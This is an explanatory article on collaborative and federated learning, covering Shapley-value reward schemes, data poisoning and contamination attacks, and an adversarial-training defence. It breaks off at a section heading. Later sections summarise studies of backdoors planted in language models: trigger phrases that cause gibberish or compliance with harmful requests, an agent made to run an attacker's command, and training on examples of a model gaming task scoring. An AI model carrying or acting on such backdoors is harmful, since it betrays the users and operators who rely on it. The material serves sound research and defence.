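# Poisoned and contaminated data in collaborative learning, and fair rewards that withstand dishonest parties

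## How several parties train one model and share the reward

In collaborative learning, several parties, such as hospitals, banks or drug companies, train one machine-learning model on data from all of them. A single hospital may have too few patients, or patients too much alike, to train a good model for predicting a disease, but several hospitals together can often train a better one than any could alone. A mediator, which is a server or broker, usually runs the training, measures what each party contributed and hands out rewards. Dishonest parties can supply data that distort the model, and they can manipulate the measurement that decides their reward. Researchers have mostly studied robust training and contribution measurement separately, as Pejo, Biczok and colleagues note in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2025).

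### Pooled data and federated learning

In the simpler setting, the parties hand over their data. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) assumes a trusted central party that gathers all the datasets, values each one and gives every party a trained model in return. The central party can inspect individual records. It can also train a model on any subset of the datasets, which the standard measures of contribution require. But the parties have to trust it with all their data, and patient privacy or trade secrecy often rules that out.

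Federated learning leaves the data with their owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google for training on mobile phones. Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current model's parameters (the numbers that define it) to a selection of parties. Each of them trains the model further on its own data, for a few passes, and sends the new parameters back. The server then averages what it receives, in proportion to the size of each party's dataset:

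$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ denotes the parameters that party $k$ returns in the round, $n_k$ is the number of records it holds, and $n$ is the total across all $K$ parties. If three hospitals hold 600, 300 and 100 records, their parameters have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the average. A formula that combines the parties' updates into one is called an aggregation rule, and this one is called federated averaging.

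McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of two digit-recognition models produced a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters. When both started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either model. Federated averaging meets this condition by starting every round from a shared model. Because each party does more training between exchanges, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a scheme in which parties send a single training step at a time.

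The cases that matter here involve a few organisations that know what their data are worth, rather than millions of phones whose owners don't negotiate rewards. In MELLODDY, a European drug-discovery project that ran from 2019 to 2022, ten competing pharmaceutical companies trained a model together. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the platform. The companies treated their laboratory measurements on candidate molecules as trade secrets and would not share them. They jointly trained the lower layers of a neural network, and each company kept a private upper layer for its own prediction tasks. A cryptographic method called secure aggregation let the server add up the ten companies' updates without seeing any single one.

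Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues (2023), in *MELLODDY*, report that the project used more than 2.6 billion data points on over 21 million molecules and improved results for all ten companies. The gains were modest, though. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts them at 4% for classification and 2% for regression, on a measure of how much closer a model comes to perfect prediction.

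### Why parties want a reward, and what they can get

Participants also noticed that companies contributing little data gained more than those contributing a lot. "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, told Amsen (2026) in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*.

A company in the first position has reason to stay away next time. Data cost money to collect, and *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) mentions hospitals that hesitate to share clinical-trial data because the trials were such a large investment. Competition is another reason to withhold data. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Xu and Wang, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of several banks that want to build a joint credit-scoring model for small businesses. A large bank with good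 data may lose market share if the smaller banks get the same model, so it holds its best data back. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) argues that when competitors collaborate and all get the same reward whatever they contribute, a self-interested party has little motive to collect data or send good updates. The remedy in this literature is collaborative fairness, which requires each party's reward to match its contribution.

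Rewards come as money or as models of differing quality. Money is the natural choice when an outside buyer pays for the model and the parties divide the proceeds. Often there is no buyer because the parties want to keep the model to themselves. For this case, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet propose in *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* that weak contributors pay strong ones. Sim and colleagues prefer to avoid money. They argue that hospitals mainly want a better model, and that a party with valuable data may have no budget for a participation fee. In their scheme, the mediator gives every party its own model, and a party that contributed less gets a model trained on noisier data. Lyu and colleagues similarly vary the reward in federated learning by giving a party with a low reputation only part of the combined update in each round.

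The mediator can copy a model freely, unlike money, so model rewards need not add up to a fixed total. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) also builds on this point.

### Putting a number on a contribution

To reward parties by contribution, the mediator needs to know how good a model each group of parties could have trained on their combined data. A utility function $v$ measures this by assigning a number $v(S)$ to every group $S$, with $v(\emptyset)=0$ for the empty group. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) point out in *What is your data worth?* that this number depends on the data, the learning algorithm and the performance measure. The measure is usually accuracy on a validation set, which is data held out from training.

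The choice of utility function is open to dispute. Sim and colleagues describe two private hospitals that build a diabetes model together, where one cares about accuracy for female patients and the other about accuracy for young ones. No validation set is neutral between them, so Sim and colleagues use a utility function that instead measures how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that small groups may have too little data to determine a model. An ordinary linear regression on 100 variables, for example, has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records, so somebody has to decide what a group with 80 records is worth. Equally defensible decisions can move a lot of credit from one contributor to another.

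Suppose the parties have agreed on $v$. The marginal contribution of party $i$ to a group $S$ that does not contain it is the change in utility when $i$ joins:

$$\Delta_i(S)=v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$$

The simplest rule uses only the value that the group $N$ of all $n$ parties would lose without $i$. This is the leave-one-out value, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$.

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, takes every group into account. Let the parties join one after another, record what $i$ adds when its turn comes, and average over all $n!$ possible orders. Adding up the orders that place the same parties before $i$ gives an equivalent formula over groups:

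$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Delta_i(S_{\pi,i})=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Delta_i(S)$$

In the first sum $\pi$ runs over the orders, and $S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of parties that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$.

Both rules belong to a larger family, the semivalues: weighted averages of marginal contributions in which the weight depends only on the size of the group. In the form that *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) uses, a semivalue is

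$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_{|S|}\,\frac{\Delta_i(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},\qquad w_s\ge 0,\quad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1}w_s=1$$

$w_s$ is the total weight on groups of size $s$, and the binomial coefficient divides it evenly among them. The Shapley value gives every size the same weight, $w_s=1/n$. The Banzhaf value gives every group the same weight, so middle sizes get more total weight because there are more groups of those sizes. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on size $n-1$.

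### Three hospitals

Take hospitals A, B and C. Alone, their data give models with utility 10, 10 and 6. A and B together reach 16, A and C reach 14, B and C also reach 14, and all three reach 20. There are six orders in which they can join:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 10 | 4 |
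| C, A, B | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 7.67 | 7.67 | 4.67 |

In the fifth row, for example, C comes first and adds 6. A then adds 8 by raising the utility from 6 to 14, and B adds the last 6. Each row sums to 20, so the Shapley values also sum to 20.

The other rules give different numbers. Leave-one-out values are 6, 6 and 4, which total 16 and leave 4 of the 20 units unassigned. They fall short because the hospitals' data overlap, so each hospital adds less when the other two are already there. Banzhaf values are 7.5, 7.5 and 4.5, which total 19.5. Giving each hospital what its data are worth alone would take 26 units, more than the 20 available.

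How the hospitals use these values depends on the form of the reward. If an outside buyer pays 20 units, A receives 7.67. A's own model was worth 10, so A would have done better alone if it could have sold that model for 10. Chen and colleagues show that the Shapley value avoids this whenever merging separate groups never lowers their total utility. Overlapping data break that condition here, because A and B are worth a total of 20 separately but only 16 together.

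Model rewards get around the problem. The scheme of Sim and colleagues, which Filter and colleagues reuse with a different measure of contribution, gives party $i$ a model of value

$$r_i=\left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_{\max}}\right)^{\rho}v(N)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest value among the parties and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\rho=1$, A and B receive the full model, worth 20, and C receives one worth about 12.2, still twice what it had alone. With $\rho=0$ everyone receives the full model and the reward no longer depends on contribution.

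If all three parties insist on the full model and can pay, the rule of Nguyen and colleagues gives each party $i$ a payment of $n\phi_i-v(N)$. A and B each receive 3 units, and C pays 6.

### The conditions of fairness

Why prefer the Shapley value over the alternatives? The usual defence is a list of conditions that a fair rule should meet.

- Efficiency: the values add up to the utility of all parties together, $\sum_i\phi_i=v(N)$, so that nothing is left over and nobody promises more than there is.
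- Symmetry: two parties that add the same to every group get the same. A and B do.
- No reward for no contribution: a party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the utility is a sum of two scores, a party's value is the sum of its values under each. Ghorbani and Zou find this reasonable because accuracy on a test set is itself a sum over test cases.
- Monotonicity: if a party's marginal contributions rise for some groups and fall for none, its reward must not fall. In the strict version it must rise.

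The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, no reward for no contribution, and linearity. Every semivalue satisfies the last three, and *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) lists efficiency as the property that sets the Shapley value apart. *Beta Shapley* (2021) drops efficiency and argues that a mediator can identify bad data equally well without it. Efficiency matters more when the goal is to divide a fixed sum of money.

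Monotonicity is the condition closest to the idea of an incentive, and leave-one-out fails its strict version. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) state in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* that a semivalue meets the strict version if every group size has a positive weight. Suppose hospital A's data complement hospital C's a little better, so that A and C together reach 15 instead of 14, and nothing else changes. A's Shapley value rises from 7.67 to 7.83, but its leave-one-out value stays at 6 because leave-one-out does not count what A adds to C alone.

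Calculating the Shapley value exactly takes a lot of computing, because it needs a trained model for every group of parties: seven for three hospitals, 1,023 for ten companies, and more than a billion for thirty parties. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) proposed the value for dividing profits among data contributors and looked for ways to approximate it. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveys many such approximations. A common method samples some of the joining orders at random. In federated learning, the mediator can also skip the retraining and test different combinations of the updates that the parties have already sent, as Pejo and colleagues explain. This is impossible under secure aggregation of the kind MELLODDY used, because the mediator never sees any individual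 party's update. In practice, a mediator therefore uses a contribution score, a number that may approximate the Shapley value well, badly or not at all.

### Another meaning of fairness

Much of the research on fairness in machine learning is about something else. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, list seven notions in federated learning alone, and contribution is the subject of only one. Group fairness concerns the people about whom a model makes predictions. *FairFedMed* (2025) defines it for medical imaging as similar accuracy, or similar rates of some kind of error, across groups such as races or genders. A common measure, which *AFed* (2025) adopts, is the gap in positive predictions between two groups:

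$$\left|\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)-\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)\right|$$

with $\hat Y$ the model's prediction and $A$ the group to which a person belongs.

Neither kind of fairness guarantees the other. A mediator can pay three hospitals exactly their Shapley values for a model that misses disease in one ethnic group. The two can also conflict. If hospital C receives a weaker model because it contributed less, its patients get weaker diagnoses, and if C serves mostly a poor minority, the reward rule widens a gap that group fairness is supposed to close. Settling rewards in money instead avoids this, provided that C can afford to pay.

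### Four kinds of party

The fairness conditions are defined in terms of $v$, which the mediator computes from whatever the parties submit. None of them requires the data to be real. Sim and colleagues stated in 2020 that they assume "honest and nonmalicious" parties, and Chen and colleagues also value the submitted data without checking them. How many problems this assumption ignores depends on who takes part.

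An honest party, meaning one that submits its real data prepared with reasonable care, can still hurt the model. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the value of patient data from 22 British health centres for predicting cancer, and the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. Their explanation is that Nottingham's patients were unusual, which does not suggest misconduct. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham did not differ significantly in age.

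A careless party means no harm but mislabels records or sends noisy ones. The Shapley value handles such data fairly well. When Ghorbani and Zou inspected training examples starting with the lowest-valued, they found the mislabelled ones early. When they added noise to images, the value of those images fell as the noise increased.

A strategic party misreports when this raises its own reward or standing. For example, it may duplicate its records to look like a bigger contributor. Pejo and colleagues call such a party rational and assume that it weighs the model's quality, its own score and the other parties' scores. A malicious party wants to harm the model or the other parties and will accept a loss to do so. A well-designed reward can change what a strategic party does, but a malicious party may not care about the reward at all.

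MELLODDY's designers considered attacks but guarded only against companies that follow the rules while trying to infer each other's secrets. Oldenhof and colleagues reason that manipulated training data can reduce the attacker's accuracy more than the others', so a company that needs a good model has no real incentive to poison it. This argument is sensible for a company whose only reward is the model. It doesn't cover a malicious party, or a strategic one whose payment depends on a contribution score, since the strategic party may be able to raise its score while leaving the model almost intact.

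## What poisoned and contaminated data do to a shared model

Poisoning means supplying training data or model updates chosen to change the model in a way the other parties do not want. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the earliest known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that learned to recognise computer worms. Few cases have been documented outside research. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than a day after launch, because conversations with Twitter users had corrupted it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. NIST attributes the scarcity of cases to attackers needing control over the training process, which is hard to get. A party to collaborative learning already has some of that control because it supplies part of the training data.

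### What attackers aim for

An attacker may want to make the model worse for everyone. NIST calls this an availability attack, because it can make the model unusable, and papers on federated learning usually call it untargeted. Mislabeling records can be enough, although the attacker may have to mislabel a large share of them. The attack lowers the model's accuracy, so a mediator that tests the model will usually notice it.

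A targeted attack changes the model's predictions only for selected cases, which can be a handful of records or a whole class. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who wants the model to mistake one class for another but get everything else right.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Write $F$ for the model, $x$ for an ordinary input with true label $y$, $\Delta$ for the trigger and $y^*$ for the label the attacker prefers. The attacker wants

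$$F(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad F(x+\Delta)=y^*$$

In image recognition, the trigger can be a small patch in a corner of the picture. NIST also mentions face-recognition systems that react to a particular pair of sunglasses or earrings.

Finally, an attacker can teach the model a false association between an ordinary attribute and a label, for instance that single men default on their debts. *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Hayes and Ohrimenko, 2018) named this a contamination attack. People with the attribute already appear among the other parties' customers, so nobody has to insert a trigger later, as they would with a backdoor. The model must still be accurate enough overall for the other parties to accept it.

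Of these attacks, only general damage reliably lowers overall accuracy, which most utility functions measure on a validation set. Suppose hospital C from the earlier example plants a backdoor that doesn't lower accuracy and whose trigger never occurs in the validation set. The utility of every group stays the same, so C keeps its Shapley value of 4.67.

### Altered data and altered updates

A party that hands over its data can poison the model only through those data. In federated learning, it can also send parameters that no honest training would produce. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason altered updates are a stronger attack than poisoned data. Federated averaging does little to limit such attacks, because a hospital whose parameters count for a tenth of the average can make up for its small weight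 by exaggerating the change it sends.

Altered data have generally done less harm in federated learning. *XFED* (2026) cites several studies in which they did little to lower the joint model's accuracy. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) mentions a finding that averaging can dilute mislabelled data until they have little effect. But an attacker may not be trying to lower overall accuracy. In *Secure-CHG*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which a fifth of the parties tried to make the model mistake one class for another, such as cats for dogs. Late in training the attack succeeded about 42% of the time on average, even though the server used an aggregation rule designed to resist outliers. According to NIST, though, federated models lose most backdoors over time if the parties that planted them do not keep taking part.

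### Two meanings of "contamination"

Statisticians used the word long before Hayes and Ohrimenko did. In the model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the data come from a mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q$$

where $P$ is the distribution one wants to learn about, $Q$ is any other distribution, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of bad data. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) describes the mechanism as a separate random decision for each record. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the record comes from $P$, and otherwise from $Q$. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, works with a stronger adversary, who first looks at all $n$ records and then replaces any $\varepsilon n$ of them with whatever it likes.

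The mixture describes how much of the data is bad, but not why. $Q$ may stand for a clerk's typing errors or for a deliberate attack, and Kamath mentions both. A contamination attack in Hayes and Ohrimenko's sense is one case, in which an attacker chooses the bad data for a purpose.

In Huber's model, the bad records are also scattered at random over all the parties, whereas an attacker can alter only its own records. If one of ten parties with equally many records alters half of its own, $\varepsilon$ is 5% for the pooled data, 50% for that party and zero for the other nine. Kamath's stronger adversary covers this case because it may replace any records it chooses.

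The difference that matters most to the other parties is the kind of harm. Statisticians worry about how far an estimate is from the truth, and Kamath points out that a single record, placed far enough from the rest, can move an ordinary average by any amount. A contamination attacker wants the overall result to look fine and concentrates the harm on one group of people. As a rough example, suppose 2,000 of 20,000 pooled records have some attribute, and an attacker gives 1,000 of its records that attribute and a false label. Only 5% of all records are now false, but about a third of the records with the attribute are false.

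### Hayes and Ohrimenko's attack

Hayes and Ohrimenko considered a small number of parties, up to about twenty, that send their data to a central server. The server runs training code that all parties have checked, and special hardware can guarantee that it runs exactly this code and leaks nothing. These measures do not protect against false records, because they only ensure that the server computes correctly from whatever it receives. The parties cannot check each other's data for anything suspicious either, because they never see it.

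Each party also submits a private validation set. The server trains a joint model on all the training data and a local model on each party's data alone. It releases the joint model to a party only if the joint model makes fewer errors than the local model on that party's validation set. Otherwise the party gets its local model. This rule discourages a party from sending junk, because junk could leave the joint model too poor to release. The attacker therefore has to supply useful data along with the false data.

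Hayes and Ohrimenko give the example of banks that train a joint model to accept or reject mortgage applications. One bank alters its records so that a certain race or gender is linked to rejection. The other banks then turn away good applicants, who may become customers of the malicious bank. That bank gains from its competitors' mistakes, and it can allow for the false link in its own decisions because it knows about it. It therefore has an incentive to poison a model it also uses, whereas MELLODDY's designers had reasoned that a company that needs a good model has no such incentive.

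To measure success, Hayes and Ohrimenko used what they call contamination accuracy. For a set $X$ of test records, a chosen attribute $a$ and a false label $\ell$, it is the share of records with the attribute to which the joint model $f_*$ assigns that label:

$$\frac{|\{x\in X: x \text{ has } a \text{ and } f_*(x)=\ell\}|}{|\{x\in X: x \text{ has } a\}|}$$

They ran the attack on three public datasets, splitting each among ten parties and letting one party alter its records. Each party had 2,000 training records for the two datasets about people and 1,075 for the newsgroup posts. The table gives averages over 50 random splits.

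| Dataset | What the model predicts | False link | No false records | 5% false records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Education level, in four classes | Black people have low education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit Card | Default on a payment | Single men default | 11% | 23% |
| News20 | Topic of a newsgroup post | "Computer" means baseball | 0% | 37% |
| News20 | Topic of a newsgroup post | "BMW" means baseball | 0% | 38% |

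In every case the joint model remained more accurate than a local one, so the server would have released it to all ten parties. Its advantage shrank as the share of false records grew, but did not disappear, because pooling the data of ten parties can easily raise accuracy by more than the false records lower it. If a tenth of the test records have the attribute and the model gets an extra 22% of those wrong, its overall accuracy falls by 2.2 percentage points.

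The 5% figure understates the attack because it is a share of the pooled data. The attacker held only a tenth of that data, so it had altered half of its own records. The random splits also made the ten parties more alike than real banks are. Because the datasets were small, Hayes and Ohrimenko tested all models on one common validation set instead of a private set for each party.

### Why three simple checks failed

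A mediator can sometimes detect the attack by checking the model's results for each label separately. On the Adult data, with 10% false records, the model's predictions of the contaminated label were noticeably less reliable than its other predictions. The difference was less noticeable with fewer false records. On the newsgroup posts, reliability varied so much among the 20 topics that low reliability on one topic was weak evidence of contamination. Even when the check works, it identifies the label but not the attribute.

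A mediator can also compare the parties' data with each other. Hayes and Ohrimenko used a standard statistical test (chi-square) to check whether an attribute was distributed differently in two parties' data. When the attacker had altered 1% of its own records, a pair that included the attacker looked no more unusual than a pair of honest parties. Above 5%, the difference was clear. The attacks in the table involved half of the attacker's records, so this test should have caught the one on the Adult data. However, the mediator has to know which attribute to test or have only a few to go through, and the test doesn't work on text because text has too many rare words. Honest parties can also fail the test for legitimate reasons, as a children's hospital would if its patients' ages were compared with another hospital's.

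The last check leaves out one party at a time, trains a model on the other parties' data and tests it on the missing party's data. (The leave-one-out value also removes a party, but it measures how much worse the model becomes.) False records should stand out, because a model trained on clean data will predict different labels for them. But Hayes and Ohrimenko found a negligible difference between the attacker and an honest party when false records made up 1% to 8% of the training set. The check also needs one extra training run per party, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

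### Training a model that does not reveal the party

Hayes and Ohrimenko propose a defence that adds a second neural network, $g$, which receives the output of the main model $f$ for a record and predicts which party supplied that record. They train $g$ to predict the party accurately, and train $f$ to predict the right label while making $g$ less accurate. This defence, which they call adversarial training, doesn't look for the attacker. The term more often refers to training on deliberately misleading inputs.

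Write $L_f$ for the average log-probability that $f$ gives to the correct label, and $L_g$ for the average log-probability that $g$ gives to the correct party. The two networks, with parameters $\theta_f$ and $\theta_g$, then play the game

$$\min_{\theta_f}\max_{\theta_g}\;\bigl(c\,L_g-L_f\bigr)$$

where the constant $c$ sets how much hiding the party matters compared with predicting well. Hayes and Ohrimenko used $c=3$.

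The idea is that the false link exists only in the attacker's data. A model that had learned it would give the attacker's records an unusual pattern of predictions, which $g$ could use to recognise them. To make $g$ fail, the model must therefore unlearn the link. The mediator does not need to know which attribute, label or party is involved.

A theorem supports this. Let $Q$ be the party that supplied a record, $F$ the prediction and $Z$ the contamination. The entropy $H(Z)$ measures how uncertain $Z$ is, and $H(Z\mid Q)$ how uncertain it remains to someone who knows $Q$. The theorem has two premises:

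- $H(Z\mid Q)=0$, which means that the party fully determines the contamination.
- $H(Q\mid F)=H(Q)$, which means that the prediction gives no information about the party.

The premises imply that $F$ and $Z$ are independent, so contamination has no influence on the predictions. Because $Q$ determines $Z$, knowing $Q$ tells us at least as much about $F$ as knowing $Z$ does, so $H(F\mid Q)\le H(F\mid Z)\le H(F)$. By the second premise, $H(F\mid Q)=H(F)$, so all three quantities are equal. Hence $H(F\mid Z)=H(F)$, which means $F$ and $Z$ are independent.

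Neither premise always holds. The first holds if $Z$ is a fact about a party, such as whether it cheats at all. It fails if $Z$ marks individual records, because when an attacker alters half of its records, knowing that a record came from the attacker does not reveal whether it was altered. The second premise can conflict with accurate prediction. If one hospital treats much sicker patients than the others, correct predictions will identify it. Hayes and Ohrimenko acknowledge that a model which predicts as well as possible and also hides the party may not exist, and that training may not find it if it does. They use the weight $c$ to balance the two goals, and the evidence that the defence works in practice comes from the experiments.

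With 10% false records in the Adult and Credit Card data and 5% in the newsgroup posts, the defended model had a much lower contamination accuracy than the undefended model, and a higher overall accuracy than both the undefended and local models. On the Adult data, the defended model's contamination accuracy was close to that of a local model trained only on clean records, regardless of how many false records the attacker supplied. A variant of the defence still helped when the attacker controlled seven of the ten parties and spread the false records among them.

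Hayes and Ohrimenko also measured how the defence affects accuracy when the parties differ. They divided the Adult data by occupation among nine honest parties, and the defence lowered accuracy only from 0.715 to 0.709. A separate network could identify the party from the undefended model's predictions 64.2% of the time, and from the defended model's 19.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 11.1% of the time, so the defended model's predictions still contained some information about the party, and the second premise of the theorem did not quite hold. The test included no attacker, so it does not show how well the defence would protect dissimilar parties.

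The defence could do more harm in other settings. It keeps only the patterns that all parties share, and $g$ cannot distinguish a true pattern found in only one party's data from a false one. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, the defence may remove what its data add to the model, and therefore much of the hospital's marginal contribution. The defence also needs a mediator that knows which party each record came from and can run both networks on it. Hayes and Ohrimenko did not test the defence in federated learning, where they expect attacks to be harder to handle because an attacker can adjust its data between rounds.

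### Backdoors in language models depend on a count

In Hayes and Ohrimenko's experiments, a larger share of false records gave a stronger false link. But for at least some backdoors in large language models, a party with a tiny share of the data can still do significant harm. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each size had its usual amount of training text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

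The backdoor did not work in any model with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Three training runs for each combination gave similar results. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In those tests, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

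Anthropic, in its account of the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complicated behaviour. Later evidence supports the doubt about complicated behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. With 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005% of the training text, it worked on 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. When the share was 200 times larger, it worked on 20%. But these backdoors survived all the later training on clean data that turned the raw model into an agent. Souly and colleagues had not tested that kind of training, and had only continued the original training on clean text, which slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

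So a mediator can't set a safe limit on a party's share of the data. One percent of the text for the 13-billion-parameter model is 2.6 billion tokens, roughly 6,000 times as many as the 250 documents contained. A mediator that examines only the big contributors, or assumes that a party can do harm only in proportion to its size, would miss such an attack. The evidence applies most directly to pooled data, since Souly and colleagues trained each model in one place. In federated learning, averaging updates might weaken a small party's backdoor, unless that party exaggerates its updates.

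The share of poisoned data matters much more for a false association than for a backdoor, probably because honest data contradict only the false association. Every honest bank has records of single men who pay their debts, and the more of these there are, the weaker the false link becomes. A backdoor's rare trigger phrase does not occur in the honest data at all, so more clean text adds no examples that contradict the backdoor.

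### Clean data can make poison stronger

Clean data can even help an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that poisoned examples with little or no effect on their own became effective when clean examples of the same kind were added. In their main experiment, they instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the user was called Michael, and none if the user had another name.

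Longer training doesn't explain this, because the copy still never answered in German when it was trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and there was no effect when all or none were poisoned.

The effect seen with messages hidden in lists of numbers also occurs in image classification. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier on images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of other digits. The patch then caused the classifier to label 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, even though those digits had never carried the patch in training. After they added 9,000 ordinary, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4, this rose to 60.5%. The patch already worked on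 the digits 0 to 4 without any clean data, but the clean images spread the backdoor to other digits.

A third experiment used examples of a model gaming the way a task is scored, each with an instruction asking it to do so. Training on these examples alone barely raised the rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions under that instruction, from 4.3% in the untrained model to 6.7%. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%. The increase is smaller than in the other experiments, and Clarke and colleagues used the highest rate each training run reached.

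Their explanation starts from an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the model could connect German with either. The task is the more prominent feature, and training settles on it. Ordinary questions do not involve lists of numbers, and so no German appears. The clean lists have the same task without Michael and without any inclination to German, which leaves the name as the only remaining explanation. A simple regression model puts this into a formula for the fraction $L$ of the trait that appears in response to the trigger:

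$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The constant $a$ is the resistance to connecting the trait with the task, and $c$, which is much larger, is the resistance to connecting it with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With those values, 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones give an $L$ of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding any number of unrelated clean examples leaves it at 0.03.

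The formula does not cover every case. One of the two language models learned the backdoor without any clean data once it had seen about 50,000 poisoned lists, and the effect disappeared in the German experiment under a simpler training algorithm. The language models were also small by current standards. Earlier studies found that clean data weakened poison or made no difference. Clarke and colleagues do not dispute those findings, and they also find that when poisoned examples are very rare, adding even more clean data lowers the effect again.

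This result is a problem for collaborative learning because the parties usually have the kind of data that strengthens the effect. For example, hospitals that jointly train a model to read X-rays all contribute data for the same task in the same format. If all of one hospital's images carry a mark that the others lack, the other hospitals supply unmarked images for contrast. A mediator could train a separate model on each party's data, find no bad behaviour in any of them, and still end up with a backdoor in the joint model.

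Assigning the blame is also hard. Suppose the mediator finds the backdoor and subtracts an amount $h$ from the utility of every group whose model contains it. If there is one poisoner and one honest party, and the backdoor appears only when their data are combined, the harm arises when the second party joins. Each party is second in half of the joining orders, so the Shapley value assigns the honest party a loss of $h/2$. If there are nine honest parties, and the poisoner's data combined with any one of theirs produce the backdoor, the poisoner bears nine tenths of the harm and the honest parties share the rest.

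Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising anything that marks the source of the data, such as templates and tags, before mixing the data. When they removed the names from all the lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. This worked because they knew what the trigger was, and they have not yet tested the approach as a defence against an unknown trigger.

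## Robust learning rules and the limits proved for them

Even when a mediator can't tell which updates are poisoned, it can choose an aggregation rule that limits how far a few parties can move the model. An update is the change a party proposes to the model, with one number for each parameter. Computer scientists call a party Byzantine if it may send anything, whether from malice or because its machine is broken, and they call a rule that works despite such parties Byzantine-robust. Below, $m$ is the number of parties, $k$ is the number of dishonest ones and $n$ is the number of records each party holds.

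### Why averaging fails

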